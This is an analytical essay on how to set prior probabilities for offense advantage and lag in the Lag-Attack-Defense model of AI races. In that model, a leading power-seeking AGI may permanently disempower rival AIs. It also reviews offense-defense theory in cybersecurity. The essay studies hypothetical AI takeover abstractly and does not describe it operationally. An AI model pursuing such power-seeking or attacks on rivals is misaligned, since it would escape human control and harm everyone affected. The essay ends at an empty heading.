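# Choosing prior probabilities for offense advantage and first-mover lag in models of AI races

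## What are the two conditions, and what does a race model do with them?

Models of AI races describe a competition in which several actors try to build very capable AI, and the first to succeed may be able to use it against the rest. The actors can be companies, states or, in some models, the AI systems themselves. Analysts use these models to study whether the competition ends with one actor that has disempowered all its rivals (a unipolar outcome) or with several capable actors remaining (a multipolar outcome). In some models, the outcome depends only on timing: how long the leader needs to attack, how long its rival needs to defend itself, and how far behind the rival is.

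Nobody has observed these durations for the kind of AI that the models describe, so anyone who wants a number from such a model has to supply prior probabilities, which are chosen before there is direct evidence about the case itself. Two conditions each need a prior, and the leader wins if either is true. The offense-favouring condition is that defense takes longer than attack. The lag-favouring condition is that the rival lags by more than the length of the attack, so the leader can finish the attack before the rival is capable of anything.

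The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein set out both conditions in *The Polarity Problem*, a 2023 draft written for a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. It seems to have stayed a draft, since the Center's *Cameron Kirk-Giannini* page lists no journal for it but lists *AI & Society* for a companion paper by the same pair. The actors in their Lag-Attack-Defense model are artificial general intelligences (AGIs) that plan strategically and seek power, though the arithmetic is the same if the actors are companies or states.

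Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think multipolar outcomes are safer for humanity. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues for much less optimism about plans for a stable multipolar world, because defensive technology will often fall short. The priors matter on either view because they set the probability of a multipolar outcome.

### The durations on a timeline

The story behind the model is short. The first AGI to arrive has a reason to disable any other system that could grow strong enough to get in its way, and it knows that it is first. The next one has a reason to protect itself. So everything depends on whether the laggard's defense is up when the leader's attack lands, and four durations fix that:

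- Takeoff time (TT): how long an AGI takes to get from first existing to acting freely on its own goals, with the ability to plan and carry out an attack or a defense.
- Lag (LT): how long after the leader the laggard arrives. The draft measures this from the start of one takeoff to the start of the other. If both takeoffs last equally long, the gap between the two arrivals at full capability is the same.
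- Attack time (AT): how long the leader needs, once capable, to plan and carry out its attack.
- Defense time (DT): how long the laggard needs, once capable, to plan and put in place its defense.

An "attack" here is any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defense. Breaking into a rival's computers does not count unless the rival never recovers, so AT has to cover everything needed to disempower the rival permanently.

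Other factors that might decide a conflict, such as computing power, money or intelligence, enter the model only by lengthening or shortening the durations. For instance, an AGI without internet access would have a longer attack time and a longer defense time.

Suppose that takeoff takes 30 days, an attack 10 days and a defense 6, and that the laggard is 6 days behind.

| Day | Leader | Laggard |
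|---|---|---|
| 0 | begins takeoff | |
| 6 | | begins takeoff |
| 30 | becomes capable, starts on its attack | |
| 36 | | becomes capable, starts on its defense |
| 40 | attack lands | defense still unfinished |
| 42 | | defense would have been ready |

The leader wins by two days. In general its attack lands at TT + AT, and the laggard's defense is ready at LT + TT + DT. The attack succeeds exactly when

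TT + AT < LT + TT + DT, which is the same as AT < LT + DT.

Takeoff time appears on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels. If the takeoff lasts 300 days instead of 30, the attack lands on day 310, the defense would be ready on day 312, and the leader still wins by two days.

The lag, however, reduces the time the laggard has to defend itself. To survive in this example, it would need a defense that takes less than 4 days, while the attack takes 10. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe this as a built-in bias towards offense, because a defender that works only as fast as the attacker starts later and therefore loses.

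Readers of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which the draft discusses, may be surprised that takeoff drops out. Bostrom imagined a takeoff with nine slow months followed by three fast ones, at the end of which the AI is strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would reach that point three months before its follower began the fast phase, and Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive advantage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein answer that the shape of takeoff makes no difference in their model, because success depends on whether a defense exists and not on how much more capable the attacker is. This is true only if the other three durations are held fixed. A leader that has become far more capable than its rival can presumably attack faster too, so Bostrom's three fast months could still affect the outcome through AT.

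### Either condition is enough, and neither is needed

Each condition on its own guarantees that AT < LT + DT, given that no duration is negative.

Under the offense-favouring condition, DT > AT, the leader wins whatever the lag is, because adding a lag to DT can only make the sum larger. Even if both actors become capable at the same moment, which is the best case for the defender, the attack is ready first.

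Under the lag-favouring condition, LT > AT, the attack lands while the laggard is still in its takeoff. The laggard cannot yet start on a defense, so it doesn't matter how quickly it could complete one.

The example in the table meets neither condition, since defense (6 days) is faster than attack (10 days) and the lag (6 days) is shorter than the attack. The leader still wins because the lag and defense together take 12 days, so the laggard is only four days into its defense when the attack lands. The draft contains a similar case, with AT at 100, DT at 50 and LT at 51, although Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use it for another purpose. They suppose that scarce resources would make attack and defense each take 50% longer without changing the lag. The attack then takes 150 and fails, because the defense and lag total only 126 (75 + 51). From this they conclude that limiting AGIs' access to resources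 would make a multipolar outcome more likely.

So the probability that at least one condition holds is a lower bound on the probability of a unipolar outcome. The bound leaves out every case in which the attack takes longer than the lag and longer than the defense, but not as long as the two together. (Once the attack takes more than twice as long as the longer of them, it fails for certain.)

The bound can miss almost all of the chance that the leader's attack succeeds. Suppose the averages are the same as in the example, 10 for the attack and 6 each for defense and lag, and each quantity varies independently along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that either condition holds is then under half of one percent, while the chance that the leader's attack succeeds is about 88 percent (these calculations are not in the draft). A reader who took the bound for an estimate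 would expect a multipolar outcome and would very probably be wrong.

### The six orderings

Ignoring ties, three durations can be ordered in six ways. A modeller can assign a probability to each order and add up the probabilities of those in which at least one condition holds. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein illustrate this with someone who is confident that the lag will last months while attack and defense take days, and who expects defense to take about half as long as attack. The first two columns below are theirs.

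| Ordering | Probability | DT > AT? | LT > AT? | Does the attack succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LT > AT > DT | .70 | no | yes | yes |
| LT > DT > AT | .20 | yes | yes | yes |
| DT > LT > AT | .01 | yes | yes | yes |
| DT > AT > LT | .01 | yes | no | yes |
| AT > LT > DT | .04 | no | no | only if LT + DT > AT |
| AT > DT > LT | .04 | no | no | only if LT + DT > AT |

The probabilities of the four orderings that guarantee the leader's victory add up to .92, which is the lower bound in the draft. Given these beliefs, the leader's probability of winning is between .92 and 1, depending on how likely the leader is to win under the orderings in the last two rows.

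The draft gives only the total of .92, so the separate sums for each condition here are arithmetic on its figures. The offense-favouring condition has a probability of .22 and the lag-favouring condition .91. The probability that both hold is .21, and .22 + .91 − .21 = .92. The offense-favouring condition therefore adds only .01 to the bound, from the single row in which defense is slower than attack but the lag is short.

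Someone who shared these beliefs about the lag but was certain that defense is faster than attack would still put the probability of a successful attack at .91. With the original beliefs about attack and defense but no lag, the probability drops to .22. In this example, the relative speed of attack and defense has little effect on the result because the lag lasts months and the attack takes days. If the lag is short compared with the attack, their relative speed matters a lot.

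The probabilities of the two conditions do not determine the bound on their own. If the offense-favouring condition has probability .22 and the lag-favouring one .91, the bound could be anything from .91 (if the first condition holds only when the second does) to 1 (if the overlap is as small as it can be). Some overlap is to be expected because both conditions depend on attack time. If permanently disempowering a rival is slow, both become less likely. A modeller who picks the two priors separately, as though they were unrelated, can easily miss this.

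Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also offer a way to get a probability instead of a bound, which is to give each duration a full probability distribution and calculate how often LT + DT exceeds AT. They do it with normal distributions:

- With a lag averaging 60, an attack averaging 6 and a defense averaging 3, a unipolar outcome is practically certain.
- With a lag averaging 15, an attack averaging 30 and a defense still averaging 3, its probability is about .003.

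This method picks up the cases that the bound misses, but it requires claiming to know much more. In both examples the lag has a standard deviation of 3, which is far more precision than anyone has about a race between AGIs. Normal distributions also give some probability to negative durations, which make no sense. The paper treats this as harmless unless one needs extreme precision, which is true for spreads this narrow but not for spreads wide enough to reflect real ignorance.

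### The authors' own case for high values

None of the figures so far is an estimate. In a handful of paragraphs, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make what they call a provisional case for giving both conditions "relatively high" probabilities, but they do not say how high. The .22 in the table is not high, which is another reason to read the table only as an illustration.

For the offense-favouring condition, they use the example of cybersecurity, which they consider one of the main ways AIs might fight. Suppose an attacker and a defender each have the resources to find one flaw in the defender's software. The defender is safe only if both find the same flaw, which is unlikely. The attacker therefore has the advantage at low levels of investment, though they note that it may shift to the defender as both sides invest more. They cite several papers in support and, in a footnote, a more sceptical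 one by Rebecca Slayton. Later in the draft, they write more confidently, describing "attack is faster than defense" as the standard view regarding cybersecurity.

Even if one grants all of that, the evidence doesn't establish the condition. The offense-defense balance measures the relative ease of attacking and defending, while the condition compares two lengths of time. The draft argues that if offense has the advantage, investment shortens attack times faster than it changes defense times, and that DT must therefore be greater than AT. The second step doesn't follow. Suppose that extra investment cuts the attack time from 100 days to 60 and the defense time from 20 days to 15. Investment has helped the attacker much more, but defense is still four times as fast. Whether the condition holds also depends on the two starting times, which the argument about flaws in software doesn't establish.

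The case for the lag-favouring condition is even weaker. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein name two things that affect the lag. One is how crowded the field is, since more projects mean smaller gaps in capability between them and a shorter lag. The other is whether capabilities grow in unpredictable jumps, in which case a long time could pass between the first AGI to make a jump and the next. Only the possibility of jumps supports a long lag, and they do not say how likely jumps are. A footnote cites Bostrom on lags in past technological races.

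Judging the lag-favouring condition also requires an estimate of how long an attack takes, in days or months. This matters less for the offense-favouring condition, which only compares attack with defense, so one can argue for it without knowing whether either takes hours or years. The lag-favouring condition compares the time an attack takes with the lag between two projects, and how fast that lag closes has no obvious connection to how fast an attack is. A three-month lag easily meets the condition if permanently disempowering a rival takes a week, but fails it if that takes a year. The draft's only estimate of attack time is the "days" that its imagined reader is confident about.

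### Assumptions that matter later

The simple model rests on eight stated assumptions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax four of them later in the draft, where there can be more than two AGIs, the AGIs may not know which is ahead, and each decides whether to attack. Several of the remaining assumptions directly affect what evidence could support a prior.

The model also assumes equal speed, though this is not among the eight. All actors have the same takeoff time, attack time and defense time. The authors mention a reason to doubt this: making an AI safe might reduce its capability (an "alignment tax"), so that a carefully built AGI would be slower than a careless one. If the laggard's takeoff in the example lasts 36 days instead of 30, it becomes capable 12 days after the leader. That is longer than the 10-day attack, so the leader wins because of the lag alone. This is easy to fix by giving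 each actor its own durations and measuring the lag between the two arrivals at full capability, regardless of when the takeoffs began. But that means guessing more numbers, so the authors prefer the simple version.

The model also allows only one round. If the leader doesn't disable the laggard at the first attempt, the outcome is multipolar. The authors defend this as a reasonable first step because they think the first encounter between two AGIs may well decide the outcome.

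The other condition is the absence of bargaining. War harms both sides, so two rational actors should usually prefer a deal to a fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein borrow from the political scientist James Fearon two reasons why a deal can fail anyway: the parties have private information that they are tempted to misrepresent, or they cannot trust each other to keep the deal. They think both apply here. After the laggard has made its concessions, the leader still gains by attacking, so the laggard has no reason to concede anything. They grant that large gains from trade could change this, which would favour a multipolar outcome. Goldstein's later paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* focuses on bargaining, but it deals with conflict between AI and humans and does not revise the Lag-Attack-Defense model.

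A less visible assumption is that the laggard starts on its defense only once it is capable. The paper suggests that human engineers could reduce DT by finding and patching flaws beforehand. But if they finish the defense before the laggard becomes capable, DT is in effect negative, and a lag longer than the attack no longer guarantees that the attack succeeds. Suppose the attack takes 10 days, the laggard is 12 days behind, and its makers complete its defenses 8 days before it becomes capable. The defenses are then ready on day 4 of the attack, and the attack fails. The lag-favouring condition is therefore sufficient only for rivals that nobody else can protect in the meantime.

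The strongest assumption is that a completed defense stops every attack and that an attack on an undefended rival always works. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein sketch an alternative from the economics of conflict, in which the chance of winning depends on how much each side has spent, for instance on the ratio of their computing power. Relative capability would then matter directly, and they acknowledge that the shape of takeoff would too. They say the all-or-nothing picture comes from cybersecurity. Partly for that reason, they advise against using the model for a conflict between AGIs and humanity, which they expect to look much more like a conventional war. The same doubt applies to a race between states, which have armies and factories as well as servers.

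## What probabilities follow if we claim to know nothing about the three durations?

A modeller who accepts the Lag-Attack-Defense model but has no idea how long an attack, a defense or a lag would last still has to assign probabilities to those durations. The traditional rule for such cases is the principle of indifference, which gives each possibility the same probability when nothing favours one over another. The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle in 1921, but the philosopher van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, follows Ian Hacking in tracing the idea to a note that Leibniz wrote in 1678.

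In the race model, the principle gives several answers. There are two outcomes, so a unipolar outcome gets a probability of 1/2. But there are also six orderings of the three durations, and the leader is certain to win under the four in which the attack is not the longest. With equal weight on the orderings, a unipolar outcome has a probability of at least 2/3. Another modeller might list the combinations of the two conditions: both hold, only the offense-favouring one, only the lag-favouring one, or neither. The leader wins in the first three, so equal weight on these four gives at least 3/4. (Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate none of this. The derivations for the race model here are original arithmetic, not results from their draft.)

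The standard objection to the principle of indifference is that the probabilities it assigns depend on how we list the possibilities. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, illustrates this with an example from Keynes. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we have no idea which, so the principle gives France a probability of 1/3. If we list the possibilities as France and the British Isles, France gets 1/2, although we have learned nothing more about the man.

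One reply is that we should be indifferent over only one of the lists. Norton finds it far-fetched that some property of a list could single it out, and adds that a sufficiently ignorant person wouldn't know which list had the property. We also can't choose the finest list, because any list can be divided further. The six orderings are finer than the two outcomes, but the ordering in which the lag is longest and the defense shortest, for example, includes races that last a week and races that last ten years, and a modeller could count those separately.

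### The same distribution for all three durations

A modeller can avoid counting cases by giving AT, DT and LT the same probability distribution and treating them as independent, so that learning one would not change the probabilities for the others. All six orderings are then equally likely, since swapping two of the durations makes no difference. The leader always wins unless the attack takes longest, so its chance of winning is at least 2/3 whatever the distribution. The distribution's shape affects only how often the leader wins when the attack does take longest.

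Suppose first that the durations are exponential, which means that an unfinished task has the same chance of finishing on any given day, however long it has already taken. The attack has an even chance of outlasting the lag. If it does, the time it still needs has the same distribution as at the start, so it also has an even chance of outlasting the defense. The attack fails only if it outlasts the lag and then the defense, which happens with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the leader wins with probability 3/4.

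Suppose instead that each duration is equally likely to take any value from zero to some maximum, and call the maximum 1. An attack of length t fails if the lag and the defense add up to less than t. On a unit square with the lag on one side and the defense on the other, the pairs that add up to less than t form a triangle with an area of t²/2. The average of t²/2 for t between 0 and 1 is 1/6, so the leader wins with probability 5/6.

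Finally, suppose the durations could be anything from minutes to decades. Two of them will rarely be similar, so the lag and the defense together usually last only slightly longer than the longer one. The attack therefore fails almost every time it is the longest of the three, which happens in a third of cases, so the leader's chance of success is barely above 2/3.

These examples do not cover the full range of possible probabilities. If the modeller is sure that all three durations are about 10 days, the leader is almost certain to win, because the lag and the defense together take about 20 days.

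No distribution that treats the three durations alike gives an even chance of a multipolar outcome, because that outcome requires one duration to exceed the sum of the other two. To get 1/2 with exponential durations, a modeller could assume that the attack takes on average about 2.4 times as long as either the defense or the lag. That is a substantive claim about attacks, and a modeller who simply writes down 1/2 probably doesn't intend to make it.

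Treating the durations alike is a substantive claim too. Norton notes that the physical symmetry of dice is a more reliable basis for equal probabilities than our ignorance is. An attack and a lag have no such symmetry, because an attack is a task that somebody carries out and a lag is a gap between two projects.

How much the model favors the leader also depends on how it divides up time. It has one duration for the leader and two for the laggard. A modeller could just as well treat the time until the laggard's defense is ready, LT + DT, as a single unknown with the same distribution as AT, which would make the leader's chance 1/2. A modeller could also split the attack into planning and carrying out, following Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's definition. With two equal exponential steps on each side, the leader's chance is again 1/2.

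But they define defense in the same way, and if we split it too, the leader has two steps to finish and the laggard has three. The next step to finish is always equally likely to be the leader's or the laggard's, so the race is like tossing a coin until there are two heads or three tails. Four tosses always settle it, so the leader finishes first if at least two of the four are heads, which has probability 11/16, or about .69.

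### Why durations usually get a logarithmic scale

Even for a single duration, "every value is equally likely" is ambiguous. Van Fraassen's example is a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. If every edge length is equally likely, the chance that a cube's edge is under 1 cm is 1/2. The chance is 1/4 if every face area is equally likely, and 1/8 if every volume is.

For attacks, we can treat either all durations or all speeds as equally likely. Suppose an attack takes between 1 and 100 days. If every duration is equally likely, the chance that it takes less than 10 days is 1/11. If every speed is equally likely, from one hundredth of an attack per day to one whole attack per day, that chance is 10/11. The choice also affects the model's output. If each of the three durations is equally likely to have any value from zero to the same maximum, the leader's chance is 5/6, or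 .83. If each of the three speeds is equally likely to have any value from zero to the same maximum, the leader's chance is about .80.

In *Prior Probabilities*, the physicist Edwin Jaynes (1968) hoped to remove this kind of ambiguity by requiring that people who know the same things about a problem start from the same probabilities. If we have no idea of the scale of a duration, we know as little about it in hours as in minutes, so the probability that its value lies between 1 and 10 should be the same in both units. A duration between 1 and 10 minutes is then as likely as one between 1 and 10 hours. More generally, any two ranges whose end points have the same ratio get the same probability, such as 1 to 10 days and 10 to 100 days.

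The probability is then uniform on a logarithmic scale, and the density at duration t is proportional to 1/t. Van Fraassen points out that this is the only distribution that doesn't depend on the choice of unit. It also removes the conflict between durations and speeds. An attack that takes between 1 and 100 days has a 1/2 chance of taking less than 10 days, whether we start from durations or speeds.

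A logarithmic scale is a sensible choice for something that might take hours or years, but it does not give a neutral prior. Norton objects that hours and minutes are not perfectly interchangeable, because someone who switches from hours to minutes knows that every number will be 60 times as large. The requirement that the prior should stay the same is therefore only plausible. The scale also covers infinitely many factors of ten, which cannot all have the same positive probability, so the modeller has to choose a shortest and a longest duration, and that choice affects the result. If all three durations have the same logarithmic prior, the leader's chance is about .72 when the longest possible duration is 100 times the shortest, .69 when it is 1,000 times, and .67 when it is a million times.

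The method also breaks down when quantities are added as well as multiplied, a problem van Fraassen credits to Peter Milne. Suppose a glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. The probability that at least half is water is .27 under a logarithmic prior on water's share of the total, but .5 under a logarithmic prior on the ratio of wine to water.

The race model also adds durations, since the attack has to beat LT + DT. If the lag and the defense each have a logarithmic prior, their sum does not. So although a logarithmic prior makes the choice of unit irrelevant, the modeller must still choose whether to put it on the two parts, which gives the attack about a 2/3 chance of winning, or on the total, which gives 1/2.

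Norton concludes that complete ignorance is not a probability distribution. Someone who knew nothing would have the same degree of belief in a claim and in each of the narrower claims that make it up. In the race model, they would be as confident that the leader wins with a lag longer than the attack as that it wins at all. These two probabilities can be equal only if the leader has no chance of winning in any other way. Van Fraassen also rejects indifference as a rule for finding prior probabilities, and quotes a later paper in which Jaynes himself calls "complete ignorance" too vague to determine a prior.

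Norton's alternative has no numbers, so it is of little use to someone who has to enter a figure in a race model. They can still start from 1/2, 2/3 or 3/4 if they say what they treated as equally likely, though none of these figures is evidence about AI races.

### A formula for unequal averages

Once there is some evidence, the three durations no longer need the same average. Let the average attack, defense and lag be a, d and l, and suppose again that the durations are exponential and independent. While an attack and a defense are both under way, the attack finishes at a rate of 1/a and the defense at a rate of 1/d. The chance that the attack finishes first, which is the chance of the offense-favouring condition, is

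p = (1/a) / (1/a + 1/d) = d / (a + d).

In the same way, the chance of the lag-favouring condition is q = l / (a + l).

For the attack to fail, it must first outlast the lag, which has a probability of 1 − q. It must then outlast the defense as well. Because an unfinished exponential attack is no nearer to its end than a new one, the probability of this is 1 − p, however long the lag was. Therefore

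P(unipolar) = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

The two conditions both involve the attack time, so they are not independent, even though this formula has the same form as the textbook one for the chance that at least one of two independent conditions holds. With equal averages, at least one of the conditions holds with probability 2/3. The formula gives 3/4 because it also counts the victories that the lower bound leaves out.

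The result is also more general than the derivation suggests, because only the attack time has to be exponential. The lag and the defense time can have any distributions, as long as all three durations are independent and p and q are the probabilities of the two conditions.

The formula gives much less extreme results than the normal distributions in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's draft. With averages of 60 for the lag, 6 for the attack and 3 for the defense, they find a unipolar outcome practically certain, while the formula gives it a probability of .94. With averages of 15, 30 and 3, they get .003 and the formula gives .39. Both methods use the same averages, so the difference comes from the shape and spread of the distributions. An exponential duration has a standard deviation equal to its average, while most of their normal distributions are much narrower.

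The exponential assumption probably errs in the other direction. It gives an attack that takes 100 days on average nearly a 10 percent chance of finishing within 10 days. An attack with many steps, each dependent on the one before, would rarely be that quick. So when attacks are slow on average, the formula probably overstates the leader's chance.

### What holds without independence

The durations may well be related. For example, a very fast AI would presumably be quick at both attack and defense. Even if we don't know how the durations are related, p and q limit the chance that at least one condition holds. That chance is at least the larger of p and q, because it includes every case in which the likelier condition holds. It is at most p + q, which counts twice the cases where both conditions hold, and it cannot exceed 1. If p is .3 and q is .4, the chance is between .4 and .7.

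The upper limit does not apply to the probability of a unipolar outcome, because the leader can also win when neither condition holds. Without assuming independence, we can conclude from p and q only that a unipolar outcome is at least as likely as the more likely of the two conditions.

### Ratios matter, not absolute times

If faster AI shortens the attack, the defense and the lag by the same factor, the winner stays the same. Dividing the condition for a successful attack by AT makes this explicit:

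1 < LT/AT + DT/AT.

Only two ratios of the durations matter, and the formula also depends only on ratios. Whether attacks take hours or years, p is .09 if defenses take on average a tenth as long as attacks, .5 if they take equally long, and .91 if they take ten times as long.

The ratio of defense to attack could therefore come from a single field in which people have timed both, such as cybersecurity, but the ratio of lag to attack has to be estimated from separate evidence on lags and attacks. With an average lag of three months, q is about .93 if the average attack takes a week and .20 if it takes a year.

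## Why might attack be faster than defense, and when does that reverse?

Most scholarship on the relative ease of attack and defense belongs to offense-defense theory, a branch of international relations that studies how this affects the risk of war. Its central concept, the offense-defense balance, originally described how hard it was to take a neighbour's territory by defeating its army. Cybersecurity writers later borrowed the concept, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rely on their work to argue that defense will probably take longer than attack.

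### Cost, success and time

In an influential 1978 article, the political scientist Robert Jervis described the offense-defense balance in two ways: how much investment in attack achieves compared with investment in defense, and how much an actor gains by moving first. Most later scholars kept only the first description. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), Glaser and Kaufmann defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. They wanted to treat the advantage of striking first as a separate concept. That separation makes this literature awkward to use for race models, where the leader's head start matters so much.

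Another political scientist, Stephen Van Evera, suggested measuring the balance not by cost but by the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, derive both measures from one function, which gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of investments by attacker and defender. The cost measure is the spending needed to reach a given level of success, and Van Evera's is the attacker's expected success at a given level of spending.

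Neither question is about time. An attacker might pay $1 million for a working method of breaking into a company and use it the same afternoon. The company could have closed the hole for $50,000, but updating every machine would have taken three months. Defense costs one-twentieth as much as attack in this example but takes far longer, and whether DT > AT depends only on the times. The cyber literature has the same gap. Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and technology at Cornell University, distinguishes three concepts of the balance in it, none of which compares durations: relative cost, payoff per unit of effort and the advantage of moving first (Slayton (2017), *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, in a footnote).

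Scholars also disagree about whether the balance can be measured. Glaser and Kaufmann were answering critics who said it had no agreed definition and could not be measured. In *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, Blagden (2021) still asks whether a meaningful balance exists. Many weapons serve both attack and defense, so it has long been unclear which to count as offensive. A race model doesn't require classifying weapons because it needs only two durations for one pair of actors, but someone still has to estimate those durations.

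### Why more effort can help the attacker first and the defender later

Some definitions treat the offense-defense balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defense, the ratio is 3:1, and $6 million should overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this ratio often changes as both sides spend more. A wall along a whole border is much more than twice as good as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can go around the half wall. Germany went around France's Maginot Line in 1940. With twice the resources on both sides, France might have fortified the rest of the border and fared better.

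The same reasoning applies to software. Let a system have N flaws, and measure effort so that one unit finds one flaw on average. If the attacker makes effort A and the defender makes effort D, the attacker can expect to know of

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

flaws that the defender has missed. This is the number of flaws that the attacker finds, multiplied by the share that the defender doesn't. With 10 flaws and equal effort, the result is 0.9 when each side finds one flaw, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 again when each finds nine, and zero when each finds all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

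In their simple model, discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. A more realistic assumption is that flaws become harder to find as fewer remain. The following illustration, which is not theirs, has 100 flaws, and each side finds a share x = 1 − exp(−e) of them at effort e. The attacker then expects to find 100 · x · (1 − x) flaws that the defender missed.

| Effort by each side | Share each side finds | Expected flaws known only to the attacker | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
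|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.69 | 50% | 25 | almost 100% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7 | 49% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 0.09 | 9% |

At the lowest effort, the two sides almost never find the same flaw, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. At high effort, the defender has also found almost all the flaws, so few of the attacker's remain usable. But if a single flaw is enough for an attack, the defender becomes safe much later than the third column suggests. Even after finding 99.3% of the flaws, it has only about an even chance of having found every flaw the attacker knows.

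The illustration assumes that both sides are equally good at searching, that all flaws are equally easy to find, that the defender fixes each flaw immediately, and that nobody introduces new ones. The last assumption favors the defender, because software changes all the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defense to win in the long run only if defenders can find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

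It also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both sides put equal effort into a tool that always found flaws in the same order, the attacker would never find one that the defender had missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe think highly optimised tools may find more of the same flaws than human searchers do, which would help the defender. The evidence they had suggested that human searchers overlap little. The security researcher Eric Rescorla had argued that attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws as defenders, and a 2017 RAND study supported him but did not settle the question. Two similar AIs might well overlap more than two groups of people.

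The reversal also requires the number of ways in to be small enough for the defender to cover them all. Missile defense may never reach that point. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, with a 90% chance of hitting it. On average, one missile in 10 gets through, so 10 get through if both sides fire 100. To stop them all, the ship would have to fire so many interceptors that they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect the attacker to keep gaining as both sides add missiles. An AI trying to remove a rival permanently could use many methods besides exploiting software flaws, and nobody knows whether the rival could cover them all.

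### From counts of flaws to lengths of time

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument for the offense-favouring condition uses the low-effort end of this curve, where each side finds one flaw. Placing AGIs there is questionable, because Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better search tools as equivalent to more investment. Two very capable AIs would probably be much further along the curve, perhaps at the end where defense has the advantage.

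Even if we knew where the actors were on the curve, we wouldn't know whether DT > AT, because the curve shows numbers of flaws, not lengths of time. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model counts the flaws each side finds in a fixed period, and both sides make all their investments in a single round. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that more rounds wouldn't change the basic pattern, but they haven't studied this in depth.

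If one unit of effort in the 100-flaw illustration takes 100 days, each side needs 100 days on average to find any particular flaw. The attacker needs only one flaw, which it finds after about one day. The defender has to find all 100, which takes about 519 days on average, or 100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100). If both sides search ten times as fast, these times fall to about 0.1 and 52 days, and the attacker is still about 500 times as fast. More effort on both sides therefore never reverses the order in a pure search, although it does reverse the trend in the number of flaws known only to the attacker.

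But later steps can reverse the order. After the search, the attacker still has to turn a flaw into a permanent victory, and the defender has to write, test and install the fixes. If the rest of the attack takes 60 days and the rest of the defense takes 30, the defender can finish first even if its search takes longer.

| Speed of search | Attack time | Defense time | Which is faster? |
|---|---|---|---|
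| original | 61 days | 549 days | attack |
| 10 times as fast | 60 days | 82 days | attack |
| 100 times as fast | 60 days | 35 days | defense |

As the search gets faster, the result depends more on the other steps. If the remaining steps of the defense took 90 days instead of 30, attack would be faster at every search speed. All these numbers are invented, and requiring the defender to find every flaw is harsh, because a defender can also detect an intruder or disconnect its machines. But the example shows that a modeller needs to know how long it takes to turn one flaw into a permanent victory and how long it takes to get fixes in place, as well as how good AI is at finding flaws.

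### Slayton's objection and the cost of Stuxnet

In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton (2017) accepts that the attacker has an advantage when both sides hunt for randomly scattered flaws in a large system. But she argues that a well-run organisation can check software for common errors before using it, scan continually for flaws and install updates. It also has complete access to its own system, while the attacker has only a limited number of ways in. She attributes most failures of defense so far to bad management, and the successes of offense to its relatively simple goals.

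Slayton therefore compares the benefit minus the cost of attacking with the benefit minus the cost of defending, for a specific operation between specific adversaries. In her view, it makes no sense to ask whether cyberspace as a whole favours offense. An organisation's skill lowers its costs, and more complex goals raise them. Damaging machinery is harder than stealing data because the attacker has to understand the physical process that the computers control. Engineers often share this knowledge without writing it down, so an attacker may need human spies to get it.

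The main case in Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* is Stuxnet, the American-Israeli computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment facilities in 2010. The paper estimates the costs and benefits for both sides. The worm set Iran's nuclear program back by less than three months. The attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions. But both sides seem to have valued the program at around $10 billion a year, so Slayton doubts that the costs mattered much to either.

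The political scientist Brandon Valeriano agreed that serious cyberattacks are difficult and expensive, but he objected to using Stuxnet as the case. In *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace* (2017), he called it a likely outlier because it was an enormous operation against an isolated plant with rather cheap security measures. He also thought researchers could get better data from public breaches and wargames.

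Slayton replied that Stuxnet is worth studying because many states want to cause physical damage through computers, as Russia did when it caused blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. She also doubted that better data could be collected, because many victims keep breaches secret and successful intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, which are part of the cost of an attack. When she asked an organiser of a National Security Agency exercise how many attempts a successful breach takes, he told her they didn't collect that information. She describes her own figures as order-of-magnitude estimates.

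One case can refute the claim that cyberattacks are always cheaper than defenses, but it cannot show how often they are. It is even weaker evidence about time, because the same spending can correspond to very different durations. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, $300 million could pay for 1,000 specialists for one year or 100 for ten years. Cost would also be a poor guide in a race where the loser is permanently disempowered, because both sides would presumably spend whatever they could. Money would then affect the outcome mainly by saving time.

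Slayton's two factors are more useful than her totals. The simple Lag-Attack-Defense model assumes that leader and laggard are equally fast, which removes most differences in skill, so the goals matter more. Permanently disempowering a rival is far more ambitious than breaking into its computers, which is a reason to expect a long attack time. But defense isn't necessarily faster. Slayton says it is usually the more complex task, and defending against every way of being disempowered could be very complex.

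### When the attacker adapts to the defense

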